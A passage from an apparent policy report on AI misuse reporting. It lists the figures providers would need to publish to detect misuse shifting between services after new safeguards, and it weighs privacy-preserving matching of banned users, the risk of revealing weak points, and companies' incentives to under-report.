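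Several proposals would widen these duties. In November 2026, a California government report recommended more incident reporting, though this is not yet law (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and says the state will need enough information about serious incidents. GovAI wants developers to report near misses as well.

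Records of near misses would help evaluators study displacement, because they want to follow the users who were blocked. But ordinary misuse is common, so regular totals would suit it better than individual reports. If companies had to file a report for every blocked fraud, officials might overlook a serious incident among them. The Frontier Model Forum raises this concern about broad definitions.

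### The figures that are missing

To test for displacement across providers, an evaluator would need five sets of figures from each of them, using the same definitions:

1. The number of accounts that obtained harmful help each week, by kind of harm, language and model.
2. The number of active accounts in the same categories, to allow for growth in use.
3. The estimated share of misuse detected, with the date of every major change in detection.
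4. The date on which each safeguard began and what it covered.
5. The number of people banned by one provider who later appeared on another.

The first four records would show whether misuse rose on one service after a safeguard began on another. The fifth would help show whether the same people were responsible. No company mentioned here publishes the full set, and Anthropic's ban totals don't fully supply any of them.

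Even complete figures from every provider would miss people who switched to a downloaded open-weight model. Police records and victim surveys would have to fill that gap. If providers recorded a large fall in fraud while a survey found no change in the number of victims, displacement to open-weight models would be one explanation to investigate.

### Privacy and the risk of advertising weak points

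The fifth figure raises the most serious privacy problem because it requires matching people across companies. Providers could turn email addresses and card numbers into codes and send them to an independent body, which would count the matches and publish only the total. A code made from a phone number can be easy to reverse because a computer can try every possible number, but a secret key held by the independent body would reduce that risk. The count would miss anyone who used a new address or a stolen API key.

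Companies should not turn such a system into a shared blacklist, because one company's mistake could then shut an innocent person out of every major service. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans and overturned 42,000 of the bans. Counting matches doesn't require any company to learn who the other companies banned.

Publishing the first figure in full could help misusers. If a table showed many successful frauds in one language, they would know where to try next. They already discuss weak points on underground forums, so secrecy protects less than it seems to, but a reliable official list would still save them effort. Companies could publish figures for broad categories after a delay of a few months and give the details to approved researchers. For biological weapons, even the broad figures may be too sensitive to publish.

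Companies also have reasons to disclose little. A company that looks harder for misuse will find more and may appear less safe than a careless rival. Matias and Zhang argue that New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports cheaper to file. GovAI suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Publishing each count with an estimate of the share of misuse detected would also help readers see whether a low count meant little misuse or little effort to find it.

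Disclosing the dates of new safeguards and changes in detection carries less risk, since misusers soon notice a new filter anyway. These dates would be a good place to start, but only if the accompanying counts are frequent enough. In an annual summary like California's, readers couldn't see that misuse rose elsewhere in April after a filter began in March, because both months would be included in the same total.
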